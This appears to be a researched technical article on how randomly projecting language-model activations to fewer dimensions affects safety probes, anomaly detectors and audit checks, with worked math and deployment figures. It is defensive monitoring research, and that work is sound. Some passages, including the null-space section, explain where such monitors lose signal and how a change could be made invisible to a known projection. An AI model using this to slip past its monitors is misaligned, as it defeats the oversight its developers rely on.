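# What Random Projections of Activations Preserve or Destroy for Safety Probes and Monitors

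## Why activations are monitored and compressed

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, usually several dozen, and at every layer the model computes a list of d numbers, called an activation, that represents the token in its context. The length d varies by model and is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. As a model reads a prompt and writes a reply, each layer produces a sequence of activations, one per token, called the activation stream.

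Activations carry information about what a model is doing, some of it before the model has written a word, and AI developers now use them for safety monitoring. A monitor is any system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or activations to flag unsafe behaviour, such as help with a cyberattack. Activations take up far more space than the text they come from, which is a reason to compress them. One of the simplest ways is a random projection, which multiplies every activation by a matrix R with m rows and d columns. The entries of R are drawn at random once, without using any data. With d = 4,096 and m = 256, the result is one-sixteenth as long as the original activation. The alternative is a fitted projection, which uses a matrix computed from a sample of activations. How much a random projection worsens a monitor's performance depends on how the monitor uses the projected activations.

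### Linear probes and how to score them

Many activation monitors are linear probes. A linear probe scores an activation x by taking its dot product with a learned weight vector w and adding an offset b. Suppose activations had only four numbers, with x = (2, −1, 0, 3), w = (0.5, 1, −2, 1) and b = −1. The dot product is 1 − 1 + 0 + 3 = 3, and adding b gives a score of 2. A developer learns w and b from examples labeled harmful or harmless. Tens to hundreds of examples can be enough, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). A conversation has many tokens, so the developer also needs a rule for combining their scores into one, such as taking the average or the maximum.

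Suppose the probe scores nine conversations. The four harmful ones get 3.1, 2.0, 1.2 and −0.4, and the five harmless ones get 1.5, 0.3, −0.8, −1.1 and −2.0. If the operator flags everything above 1, the monitor catches three of the four harmful conversations and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 1.8 removes the false alarm but misses the harmful conversation that scored 1.2. AUROC measures the ranking without fixing a threshold, as the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. The harmful conversation scores higher in 17 of the 20 harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for chance.

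A monitor with a good AUROC can still perform badly in use, because nearly all real traffic is harmless and a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 mistaken flags per million harmless conversations. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, therefore evaluates monitors with a modified AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and spaces them logarithmically to give the low rates more weight.

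### Probes on live traffic

Probes are attractive mainly because they add so little computation. The usual way to screen a model's traffic is to have a second language model read it, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate adds about 25% more computation when Claude 3.5 Haiku screens the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe reuses activations that the main model has to compute anyway. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons, and tested them on prompts that included some 2,500 from red-teamers, people who try to break safeguards on the developer's behalf. The better linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no added computation (the study's figure of 0.1% is illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential). However, the red-teamers had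 been attacking other classifiers, so the result is only weak evidence of how well probes would work against an attacker who knows they are there.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studies a vaguer target: conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. The researchers trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested the probes on six outside datasets. Mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models using about a million times as much compute. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. Some of the errors were crude. For example, a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" counted as high-stakes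 until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A probe like this could not safely block users alone, but it could pick out conversations for closer review.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests probes that detect cyber-offensive prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash from the activations of a single middle layer. Its error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as the classifier, 2.64% for the selected probe, and 6.18% for a plain linear probe averaged over tokens. Although more elaborate than a linear probe, the selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, although the error bars are wide.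 These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Determined attackers still get through, and some probes that do well on short prompts raise many false alarms on very long ones.

The most detailed operating figures come from Anthropic's follow-up work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for one month from 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on it. A linear probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a language-model classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal and used about one-fortieth of the computation that a single language-model classifier would have needed to read every exchange. In separate testing, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the system and found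 one high-risk vulnerability.

Cost is one reason for interest in activations. Another is the UK AI Security Institute's finding, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on as models solve more difficult problems without it.

### Capturing the activation stream

In a research notebook, a model processes one prompt at a time, and reading an activation takes a few lines of code. This is harder in commercial serving, where engines such as vLLM process many users' requests together. Each layer works on a single table whose rows belong to different conversations, and the arrangement changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library of the same name that tracks which rows belong to which conversation.

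The operator writes a configuration file that specifies the layers, the token positions (such as the last token of the prompt or every second token of the reply) and the probe that should receive the activations. The library then attaches hooks, small functions that run whenever a layer finishes. At each step, the first hook uses the engine's schedule to match each row of activations to its request and token. The library copies the requested rows to the host computer's memory. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, a layer outputs two parts that the next layer adds together, so a hook that takes only the first part gets something quite different from the activation the probe was trained on.

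From there an activation takes either an inline or an asynchronous route. On the inline route, generation waits while the probe runs, and the probe can abort the reply. In Khatri's demonstration, a toxicity probe on the small model GPT-2, with a test AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85 depending on the layer, stopped the reply to an insult after a single token. On the asynchronous route, the activation joins a limited-length queue, which the probe processes separately from generation. If the probe falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest entries. With a deliberately slow probe, that setting lost about half of the 1,008 activations, while a lossless setting kept them all but cut generation speed by 53%.

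Those measurements were made with GPT-2 on a laptop processor. In the ordinary tests, the overhead was too small to distinguish from run-to-run variation. Khatri makes no claim about the graphics processors that production systems use, and the vLLM connection is still experimental. The library's logs record only the shape and number format of each activation, so an operator who wants to archive the activations themselves has to add that step. The asynchronous route is the natural place for it, and a random projection could run there just before the activation leaves the machine.

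### When compression is worth doing

Compression would not help the probes described so far. A linear probe already reduces an activation's 4,096 numbers to a single score, after which the activation can be discarded. The running average that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use carries only one number from one token to the next. Kramár and colleagues show that even a probe that weights tokens by learned attention needs just two running numbers per attention head. Projecting the activation first would take 256 dot products, one for each row of R, whereas applying the linear probe directly takes only one, with w.

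Random projection also can't reveal any signal that a linear probe on the original activation would miss. A probe with weights v on the projected activation Rx has the score v·(Rx), which equals (Rᵀv)·x, so it is a linear probe on the original activation with a more restricted choice of weights. Similarly, a developer with ten known probes can just store ten scores per token. Compression becomes useful when nobody yet knows which scores to compute, or when the calculation needs the whole activation. There seem to be four main cases, and they have different requirements.

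An archive of activations would let an investigator train a new probe and run it on earlier traffic. This matters because monitors may miss concepts that nobody thought to include. McKenzie and colleagues call choosing those concepts in advance a significant practical challenge and warn that overlooking one could leave a blind spot. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also counts investigating incidents after they occur as part of oversight. Probe research already uses stored activations routinely. For example, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reuses one stored set across many probes and finds that loading the data from disk takes longer than the matrix multiplication that follows.

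An alternative to storing activations is to keep the text and run the model again when a question comes up. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations when a probe uses a single layer. They report that Anthropic's team prefers to regenerate them during training, which makes sense for probes that use every layer, since storage grows with the number of layers. Re-running the model seems better as long as the text, the exact model and some spare computing power are all available. Stored activations are useful when one of these is no longer available, for instance because the developer has retired the model or may not retain users' messages.

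Such an archive has to preserve the gap between harmful and harmless activations, relative to the noise, along directions that are not yet known. The best argument for a random matrix over a fitted one is that the fitted matrix may drop a direction that looked unimportant in the sample. Some loss is unavoidable with either. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used compression because its storage needs left no other feasible option, and it points out that the choice of method limits the conclusions the data can later support.

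An operator might send compressed activations to a second machine or an outside auditor, who runs a reference copy of the model on the same text and compares the results. The projection then has to preserve the distance between two versions of the same activation. Even two honest runs will differ slightly. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size, the number of requests processed together, and found that activations moved by a median of about 1% of their length in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. The checker therefore needs to tell a 1% difference from a larger one. A projection can meet this requirement easily because the distortion it introduces is proportional to the distance. If it changes the squared distance by up to 10%, a true difference of 1% will measure between 0.95% and 1.05%.

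**Similarity search.** Given one activation from a known attack, an investigator may want to find the most similar ones in the archive. This depends on the order of the distances, which small errors can change when distances are nearly equal. In Khatri's measurements, the same rounding noise changed only 0.076% of probe verdicts at the end of the prompt, but it lowered the average overlap of ten-nearest-neighbour lists to 0.95. A 10% distortion is larger than that noise and should disturb many more of these lists. Near-duplicates of the query will probably still rank first, but a 256-number projection is unlikely to preserve the exact ranking of the hundred closest matches.

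**Anomaly detection.** Some monitors have no examples of harm to learn from, so they flag unusual activations. Many use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average after dividing each direction by its usual spread. These monitors need the projection to preserve the spreads as well as the distances. Suppose ordinary activations vary by 10 units along one direction and by 0.1 along another. A shift of 1 unit along the second direction is ten times the normal variation, so a detector with the full activation would easily catch it. A random projection mixes thousands of directions into each of its outputs, so the variation of 10 can easily hide the shift of 1. The detector could then miss the anomaly even though unscaled distances between activations might barely change.

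## What a random projection guarantees about distances

Randomly projecting activations from 4,096 numbers to 256 changes a typical squared distance by about 9%, close to the 10% assumed above for reference checks and similarity search. This is a mathematical result that holds for any vectors, so it doesn't need to be measured on a language model. Keeping every distance in a large archive within 10% would take far more than 256 numbers.

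### Drawing the matrix

A Gaussian projection fills R with independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m, so at m = 256 the entries have a standard deviation of 1/16. A random orthogonal projection instead uses m perpendicular unit vectors as its rows, with every orientation equally likely, and multiplies the result by √(d/m). William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss used the orthogonal kind in the 1984 paper that started the subject, according to Freksen's *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021). The factor √(d/m) corrects for the length lost in projection. Keeping 256 of 4,096 perpendicular directions keeps, on average, one-sixteenth of a vector's squared length, so multiplying the projected vector by √16 = 4 restores the squared length on average.

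The same matrix R must multiply every activation. Matrix multiplication is linear, so Rx − Ry equals R(x − y), and the distance between two projected activations is the length of their projected difference. Any guarantee about how R changes the length of a single vector therefore also applies to the distance between two activations.

A method that takes less computation is to keep 256 of the 4,096 coordinates, chosen at random. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction in Linear Time* (Lim and Durrant, 2017) shows that this preserves distances well when the vectors' length is spread fairly evenly over the coordinates. Otherwise it can fail badly. If two vectors differ in only one coordinate, that coordinate has a one-in-sixteen chance of being kept, and if it is dropped, the two vectors become identical. Each output of a Gaussian or orthogonal projection mixes all 4,096 coordinates, so the way a vector's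 length is spread makes no difference.

### Why squared lengths survive

Let u be the difference between two activations. Each row of a Gaussian R produces one output, a sum of the entries of u with random normal weights. That sum is normal with mean 0 and variance |u|²/m, so its square averages |u|²/m, and the m squares add up to |u|² on average.

For example, let u = (2, −1, 0, 3), which has squared length 14, and let m = 2. Suppose the two rows, before scaling, are (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8) and (−0.9, 0.4, 1.5, 0.6). Their dot products with u are 4.6 and −0.4. Scaling each by 1/√2 halves the squares, so the projected squared length is (21.16 + 0.16)/2 = 10.66, which is 24% too low. The error is usually larger than this with only two rows.

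Adding rows to R reduces the error in proportion to 1/√m. The ratio |Ru|²/|u|² is the average of m independent squared standard normals. Each has mean 1 and variance 2, so the average has variance 2/m and standard deviation √(2/m), regardless of the original dimension d. At m = 256 the standard deviation is 0.088, which means an error of about 9% in the squared distance and roughly half that, 4.4%, in the distance itself.

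For a Gaussian random projection to m dimensions, the ratio of projected to original squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, divided by m, as Jain notes in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2026). At m = 256, the squared distance will therefore be off by more than 10% for about 26% of pairs, and by more than 20% for 2.4%.

Orthogonal rows give slightly smaller errors. *Random Projections with Optimal Accuracy* (Skorski, 2021) derives a variance of 2(d − m)/(m(d + 2)) for them and proves that no random projection that is right on average can have a smaller one. In the running example, the typical error falls only from 8.8% to 8.6%. The advantage grows as m approaches d, and at m = d an orthogonal R is a pure rotation with no error. The calculations below use the Gaussian version because it is simpler.

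### From one pair to a million activations

An archive contains many activations, and an operator might want all the distances among them to be right at once. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma says that this is possible. For any N points and any ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into m dimensions that changes no squared distance by more than a fraction ε, provided m is at least some constant times (log N)/ε². Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give a short argument with an explicit constant:

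m ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For any one pair of points, the chance that the projection makes the squared distance too large by more than a fraction ε is at most exp(−(m/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)). The same bound holds for making it too small. When m is as large as the formula requires, each chance is at most exp(−2 ln N) = 1/N², so the pair fails with probability at most 2/N².

The rest of the proof uses the union bound, which limits the chance that at least one of several events happens to the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each fails with a chance of at most 2/N², so the chance that any pair fails is at most N(N − 1)/2 × 2/N² = 1 − 1/N. A single draw of R therefore has a chance of at least 1/N of succeeding for every pair. Since this chance is above zero, a suitable matrix must exist.

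The inequalities in the proof are loose, so the actual success rate is far higher than the one in a million guaranteed for a million points. For a million points and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 663 dimensions. Calculated from the exact chi-square distribution, the chance that at least one pair fails in a single draw is then below 0.1%. The function *sklearn.random_projection.johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim* in the Python library scikit-learn applies the same formula and describes the result as a "safe" number of dimensions, which seems fair in this case.

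The table gives the value of m that the formula requires for three archive sizes, rounded to the nearest ten. The last column gives the share of pairs that would miss the same target at m = 256.

| Allowed error ε | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion | Pairs beyond ε at m = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,920 | 11,840 | 17,760 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 1,590 | 3,190 | 4,780 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 330 | 660 | 990 | 0.00004% |

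The required number of dimensions depends much more on the allowed error than on the number of points. Going from a million points to a billion raises it by only half. For a million activations of 4,096 numbers each, the formula at ε = 0.1 requires nearly three times as many numbers per activation. The lemma is therefore no help with compression at this accuracy, since an operator could store the originals in less space with no error. The requirement falls below 4,096 only when ε exceeds about 0.175.

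At m = 256, the formula gives a guarantee with ε = 0.5 for about 200 activations. Beyond roughly 43,000 activations, it gives no guarantee for any ε below 1. Forty-three conversations of a thousand tokens each would reach that number.

This is consistent with the 9% error for a typical pair, because the lemma concerns the worst of the roughly 500 billion pairs that a million activations form. At m = 256, we should expect only around 200,000 of those pairs to be off by more than half. Whether these errors matter depends on the task. An auditor who makes a million comparisons, each between one activation and its own reference copy, should expect fewer than one error of that size. A search through all the pairs for extreme distances is much more likely to be affected, because the largest errors can themselves produce extreme distances.

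### Could a better method use fewer dimensions?

For worst-case data, no map can use substantially fewer dimensions than the lemma gives. Johnson and Lindenstrauss had already shown that the dependence on log N is unavoidable. Larsen and Nelson proved in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) that linear maps also need the 1/ε² factor. Their second paper, *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (2016), extended the result to nonlinear maps. For some sets of N points, m must be at least a constant times log(ε²N)/ε². With a million points in 4,096 dimensions, their theorem applies to any ε above about 0.07. Noga Alon and Bo'az Klartag later covered smaller values of ε.

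The 2016 proof is a counting argument. Larsen and Nelson take the coordinate directions and add many vectors, each a scaled sum of a small subset of those directions. Each added vector has a dot product of 16ε with every direction in its subset and 0 with every other direction. A map that preserves squared distances to within ε can shift these dot products by at most 4ε, which is too little to close the gap, so each vector's subset can still be identified from the mapped points. There are so many ways to choose the subsets that a space with too few dimensions cannot hold a distinguishable set of mapped points for each choice.

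In August 2026, Jain proved that a linear map can always achieve the lower bound up to a constant factor, using a construction found by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. For a million points at ε = 0.1, the possible saving is modest, since the logarithm falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, leaving constants aside. Jain's map is also a fitted projection, built from the points themselves. For matrices drawn without looking at the data, Freksen credits two independent groups (Kane, Meka and Nelson, and Jayram and Woodruff) with showing that the existing bound on the number of dimensions needed to preserve the distance between a single pair of points is already optimal up to a constant factor. These lower bounds leave their constants unspecified, so they cannot settle whether 500 dimensions could replace 663.

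Real data may need fewer projected dimensions than the worst case. If all the points lie in a subspace of t dimensions, a random projection with m proportional to t log(t/ε)/ε² preserves every distance within that subspace, including distances between unseen points. This would be a large improvement if t were 10, but no improvement if t were in the thousands.

### Dot products

Many calculations use dot products instead of distances, and a linear probe's score is one of them. A random projection preserves dot products on average, but their errors behave differently. For a Gaussian R, Choromanski, Rowland and Weller (2017), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Structured Random Orthogonal Embeddings*, give the variance of (Ru)·(Rv) as

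(|u|²|v|² + (u·v)²) / m

A row r with standard normal entries contributes the product (r·u)(r·v) to the estimate of u·v. This product has mean u·v, and its square has mean |u|²|v|² + 2(u·v)². Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of |u|²|v|² + (u·v)², and averaging over m independent rows divides this by m. Setting v = u gives 2|u|⁴/m, which matches the result for squared lengths. Orthogonal rows lower the variance by about 6% in the running case.

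Small dot products have large relative errors because the term |u|²|v|² does not shrink with them. Suppose u and v both have length 1. If their true dot product is 0.5, the typical error at m = 256 is 0.07, or 14%. If the true dot product is 0.01, the typical error is 0.06, six times the true value, and the projected dot product has the wrong sign about 44% of the time.

This is because the dot product equals (|u + v|² − |u − v|²)/4. When u and v have length 1 and are perpendicular, both squared lengths equal 2. The projection can change each by up to about 9%, or 0.18. The subtraction cancels the 2s but leaves the errors, because u + v and u − v point in different directions and R distorts them differently.

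Any component that two activations share cancels out of their distance but stays in their dot product. Suppose activations have length 100, mostly because they share a large average vector, and each differs from that average by only 30. At m = 256, the dot product of two raw activations would have a typical error of at least 625. If the operator subtracts the average before projecting, the typical error falls to about 56 for activations that deviate in unrelated directions. Operators should therefore centre activations first whenever the calculation allows it.

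### Activations that arrive later

The lemma covers a finite set of points chosen before R is drawn, while a monitor has to handle activations that do not exist yet. The probabilities still apply to a new activation if it comes from ordinary traffic and does not depend on R, so its distance to each stored activation has the same 9% spread. The union bound now runs over N pairs instead of N(N − 1)/2, so with a million stored activations and ε = 0.5, about 460 dimensions give a 99% chance that all of the new activation's distances are acceptable. But the 1% chance of failure applies to each new activation, so over thousands of them some will probably fail. Narayanan and Nelson (2018), in *Optimal terminal dimensionality reduction in Euclidean space*, draw the same contrast between stored points, which an operator can check in advance, and later queries.

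The probabilities no longer apply once the new activation depends on R. R has 256 rows and 4,096 columns, so its null space, the set of vectors it sends to zero, has 4,096 − 256 = 3,840 dimensions. For any v in this null space, x and x + v have identical projections, however long v is.

At m = 256, a direction chosen without regard to R has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing even half of its squared length. But someone who knows R could deliberately construct a change to an activation that is completely invisible after projection, by taking any change and removing its component in the row space of R. On average, this removes only one-sixteenth of the squared length, so the remaining change is about 97% as long as the original. Attackers normally control text and not activations, so producing such a change would be harder than calculating it, but an operator would still be wise to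 keep R secret.

Narayanan and Nelson point out that any matrix with fewer rows than columns maps some nonzero vectors to zero, so it cannot preserve the distance from a stored point to every possible new one. They show that a nonlinear map can preserve these distances, with m still of the order of (log N)/ε². But mapping a new point this way requires comparing it with the original stored points, which an operator who wanted to save space would no longer have.

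*On Adaptive Distance Estimation* (2020) instead stores many independent projections of each point. For any query, at least 90% of these projections must give a nearly correct distance. The algorithm picks some of them at random each time and combines their estimates so that the answer is right if at least 60% of those picked are right. This protects against queries chosen using knowledge of the matrices, but it doesn't save space. Fifteen projections to 256 numbers each have only 3,840 rows in total, fewer than the activation has dimensions, so some changes are invisible to all fifteen. Meeting the 90% requirement despite these fifteen failures takes at least 150 projections, which together contain more than nine times as many numbers as the original activation.

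### One matrix, one set of errors

Averaging over many tokens may not reduce projection error at all, though it usually reduces noise. The 9% figure describes how much the result would vary between draws of R, but an operator draws R once and keeps it. If that R makes squared distances along some direction v 9% too large, it will do so on every token, for any two activations that differ along v. Averaging does help when the differences point in many unrelated directions, because R stretches some and shrinks others.

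Drawing a new matrix for each activation would make the errors independent, but the projected activations would no longer be comparable. If x is projected with one matrix and y with another, they will end up far apart even if x and y are identical.

The operator could instead project every activation with the same K independent matrices and average the K squared distances. *Random projections* (Cannings, 2019) reviews ensemble methods based on the same principle, which combine results from many projections to reduce their variance. For squared distances, the typical error becomes √(2/(Km)), so sixteen projections of 256 numbers would reduce it to 2.2%. But those sixteen projections take up 4,096 numbers, as many as the original activation. Stacking K Gaussian matrices and rescaling them gives one Gaussian matrix with Km rows, so the improvement comes entirely from storing more numbers.

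Because the error is fixed, an operator who has kept R can measure it. If a direction v later becomes of interest, the operator can compute |Rv|²/|v|² and divide squared projected distances along v by the result. This corrects the scale exactly for activations that differ only along v. It cannot separate v from other directions that R has mixed with it, and that mixing still affects a linear probe on projected activations.

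## How linear probes fare after a random projection

An operator who has stored 256 numbers per activation can score them with a linear probe in three ways. If a probe w has been trained on full activations, the operator can multiply its weights by the projection matrix R and score each stored activation as (Rw)·(Rx) + b, which requires no data. The operator can also fit 256 new weights to labelled examples after projection. Finally, the operator can use the covariance of a sample of full, unlabelled activations to compute the 256 weights whose scores come closest to those of w. On the same projected data, one method can perform close to chance while another still works.

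### Projecting the weights along with the data

Suppose a probe w has length 1 and no offset, an activation x has length 100, and the true score w·x is 5. At m = 256, the formula for the variance of projected dot products gives a variance of (100² + 5²)/256 = 39.2, so the typical error is 6.3, which is larger than the true score.

The projected score (Rw)·(Rx) equals (RᵀRw)·x, so the operator effectively applies the weights RᵀRw to the original activation. These weights are nearly w plus a random vector that is perpendicular to w and about √(d/m) = 4 times as long. An activation of length 100 typically has a component of 100/√4,096, or about 1.6, along a random direction. Multiplying this by the random vector's length of about 4 gives the error of about 6.

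The score of 5 becomes negative for 21% of draws of R. *Structure-aware error bounds for linear classification with the zero-one loss* (Kabán and Durrant, 2017) gives an exact formula for this probability and shows that it depends only on m and the angle θ between w and x, not on the original dimension d. The paper also proves a simpler upper bound, exp(−m cos²θ/2). With cos θ = 0.05 this bound is 73%, too far above the actual 21% to be much use.

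Most of this error comes from the average activation. Suppose, as before, that activations share a large average vector μ and differ from it by only 30, and that w·μ = 0. If the operator subtracts μ before projecting, the typical error falls to √((30² + 5²)/256) = 1.9, and the chance of a wrong sign falls to about 0.4%. If w·μ is not 0, the operator can calculate its exact value once and add it to the offset.

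Subtracting the mean doesn't change the ranking of activations, because the term (Rw)·(Rμ) is the same for every activation and leaving it in shifts all the scores equally. The AUROC stays the same, but a threshold carried over from the original probe will typically be wrong by about 6. An operator who forgot to centre the archive can still subtract Rμ, the average of the stored vectors, but w·μ has to be computed from full activations.

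### What a retrained probe can achieve

Retraining can't be judged by the error in individual scores, because the new probe isn't trying to reproduce the old ones. The relevant quantity is how far apart it puts the two classes. Let δ be the difference between the mean harmful activation and the mean harmless one, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, meaning the variation within each class. A probe with weights w separates the class means by w·δ, and its scores have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The ratio of the two is largest when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, the choice known as Fisher's linear discriminant. The best possible separation D is then given by

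D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Suppose the class means differ by 3 along one direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and by 2 along another, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. If the two noises are uncorrelated, then D² = (3/3)² + (2/0.5)² = 17. Nearly all the separation comes from the second direction, even though the means are closer together there.

If the noise is normal and the same in both classes, the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is because the gap between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean D and standard deviation √2.

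Projection turns δ into Rδ and Σ into RΣRᵀ, so the best separation on projected activations is given by

D_R² = δᵀRᵀ(RΣRᵀ)⁻¹Rδ

This cannot exceed D², since every probe on Rx is also a probe on x. The size of the drop depends on Σ.

When the noise is equal in all directions, D_R² is m/d times D² on average. The table is for a concept with D = 4 at d = 4,096 and assumes enough labelled examples to find the best weights. The last column is for projecting the original probe's weights with a Gaussian R. All the figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured on a model.

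| m | Separation after retraining | AUROC after retraining | AUROC with projected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 4.0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 2,048 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 512 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Projecting to m = 256 turns an excellent probe into a mediocre one, even though it changes a typical distance by only about 4%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the class means are 4 apart. The noise vector has length √4,096 = 64, but it is spread over 4,096 directions, and only 1 unit of it lies along δ. After projection, the means are still about 4 apart and the noise vector is still about 64 long, but it is spread over only 256 directions. This puts 64/16 = 4 units along each one, so the separation falls from 4 to 4/4 = 1.

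The draw of R matters little here. At m = 256 the AUROC would vary by only about 0.01 from one matrix to another.

Engineers derived this loss for sensors before anyone applied it to language models. *Signal Processing With Compressive Measurements* (Davenport, Boufounos and colleagues, 2010) studies a receiver that must decide whether a known signal is present in random noise but records only m random combinations of the d samples. The signal's strength relative to the noise falls by √(m/d), as in the table, because the noise is present before the projection and is compressed with the signal. A strong signal can still be detected reliably after this loss, and one with D = 10 would have an AUROC of 0.96 at m = 256. In the paper's simulations, the best and worst of 100 random matrices performed much like the predicted average, and matrices of random plus and minus ones did as well as Gaussian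 ones.

They accept the loss because random measurements can later be tested for signals that nobody had thought of when the sensor was built. An operator might archive projected activations for the same reason.

Averaging over tokens can recover some of the separation lost in projection. If the noise were independent from token to token, averaging 16 projected activations would restore the separation from 1 to 4. But neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so it would probably take more than 16. The same averaging would also improve separation in the full activations.

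### Computing a substitute from the covariance

An operator who has a good probe w but no labelled examples in projected form can do better than projecting its weights. Let C be the covariance matrix of full activations on ordinary traffic. Among all probes on the projected activations, the one whose scores have the smallest average squared difference from w's scores has weights

v = (RCRᵀ)⁻¹RCw

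This is ordinary least-squares regression, so the operator doesn't need to compute the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix C. The operator can instead run the original probe on a few thousand full activations, project the same activations, and regress the probe's scores on the 256 projected numbers.

If w is the Fisher probe Σ⁻¹δ and the operator uses the noise covariance Σ for C, then RCw becomes Rδ. The substitute is then (RΣRᵀ)⁻¹Rδ, which is the best retrained probe. Using the covariance of a mixture of both classes changes only the substitute's length. The substitute therefore performs as well as a probe retrained with unlimited labels, provided the original probe was good. If w relies on a spurious pattern, the substitute will reproduce that too.

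When activations vary equally in all directions, the formula reduces to v = (RRᵀ)⁻¹Rw. Davenport and colleagues call this the orthogonalised estimator and compare it with the direct estimator Rw. They find almost no difference when m is small and a noticeable one only when m is large, which agrees with the last two columns of the table. If R has orthogonal rows, the two estimators rank activations identically.

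Even the best substitute reproduces individual scores poorly in this case. At m = 256, it accounts for only one-sixteenth of the variance in the original scores, a correlation of 0.25. Least squares also shrinks its output towards the average, here by a factor of about 16, so the operator has to set a new threshold.

### When the noise is concentrated

The table above assumes equal noise in all directions, but activations needn't satisfy this. If a few directions carry much of the variation, the loss can range from zero to worse than in that table, depending on the concept's direction. The next table compares four cases, each starting with D = 4 (an AUROC of 0.998) and projecting to m = 256. "Noise" means standard deviation, and the middle column applies to both the best retrained probe and the substitute.

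| Where the noise is | AUROC, retrained or substitute | AUROC, projected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all 4,096 directions | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten times larger along the concept's own direction | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| A hundred times larger along 100 other directions | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Only in 100 directions, which include the concept's | 0.998 | 0.99 |

In the second case the concept lies along a noisy direction, so the class means must be far apart to give D = 4 in the first place. Write λ for the noise variance along the concept's direction and σ² for the variance along every other. The separation after projection is then, to a close approximation,

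D_R² = |δ|² / (λ + σ²(d − m)/m)

At m = 256, the projection adds 15σ² to the existing noise variance. If λ = σ², the variance rises from σ² to 16σ² and the separation falls to a quarter of its original value. If λ = 100σ², the variance rises from 100σ² to 115σ², which hardly reduces the separation.

In the third case, the concept instead lies along a quiet direction, and a random projection mixes the 100 loud directions into every output. A probe with projected weights picks up all of this noise and is barely better than chance. A retrained probe can choose weights that cancel the loud directions, but this uses up 100 of its 256 dimensions. The remaining 156 keep about 156/3,996 of D². With 256 or more loud directions, the probe could not cancel them all, and retraining would fail as well.

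In the fourth case, all the variation lies in a 100-dimensional subspace, and the projection keeps 256 dimensions. R maps this subspace without merging any two points, so a linear map can invert it exactly and a retrained probe loses no performance. Projecting the weights still lowers performance slightly, because R stretches the subspace unevenly and Rw doesn't correct for that.

Theorems about Fisher's discriminant on projected data make part of this precise. Kabán (2016), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Compressive Fisher Discriminants in terms of the Effective Dimension*, bounds the error rate for two normally distributed classes. With equal covariances and plentiful training data, and leaving out an allowance for an unlucky R, the bound amounts to a separation of at least

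√m |δ| / (√Tr(Σ) + √(m λ_max))

where Tr(Σ) is the total noise variance over all directions and λ_max is the largest variance in any one of them. The dimension d doesn't appear. For equal noise at m = 256, the formula gives 0.8, compared with the true value of 1.0. In the third case it gives about 0.02, when the true value is 0.79, because it takes no account of a retrained probe's ability to cancel a limited number of loud directions.

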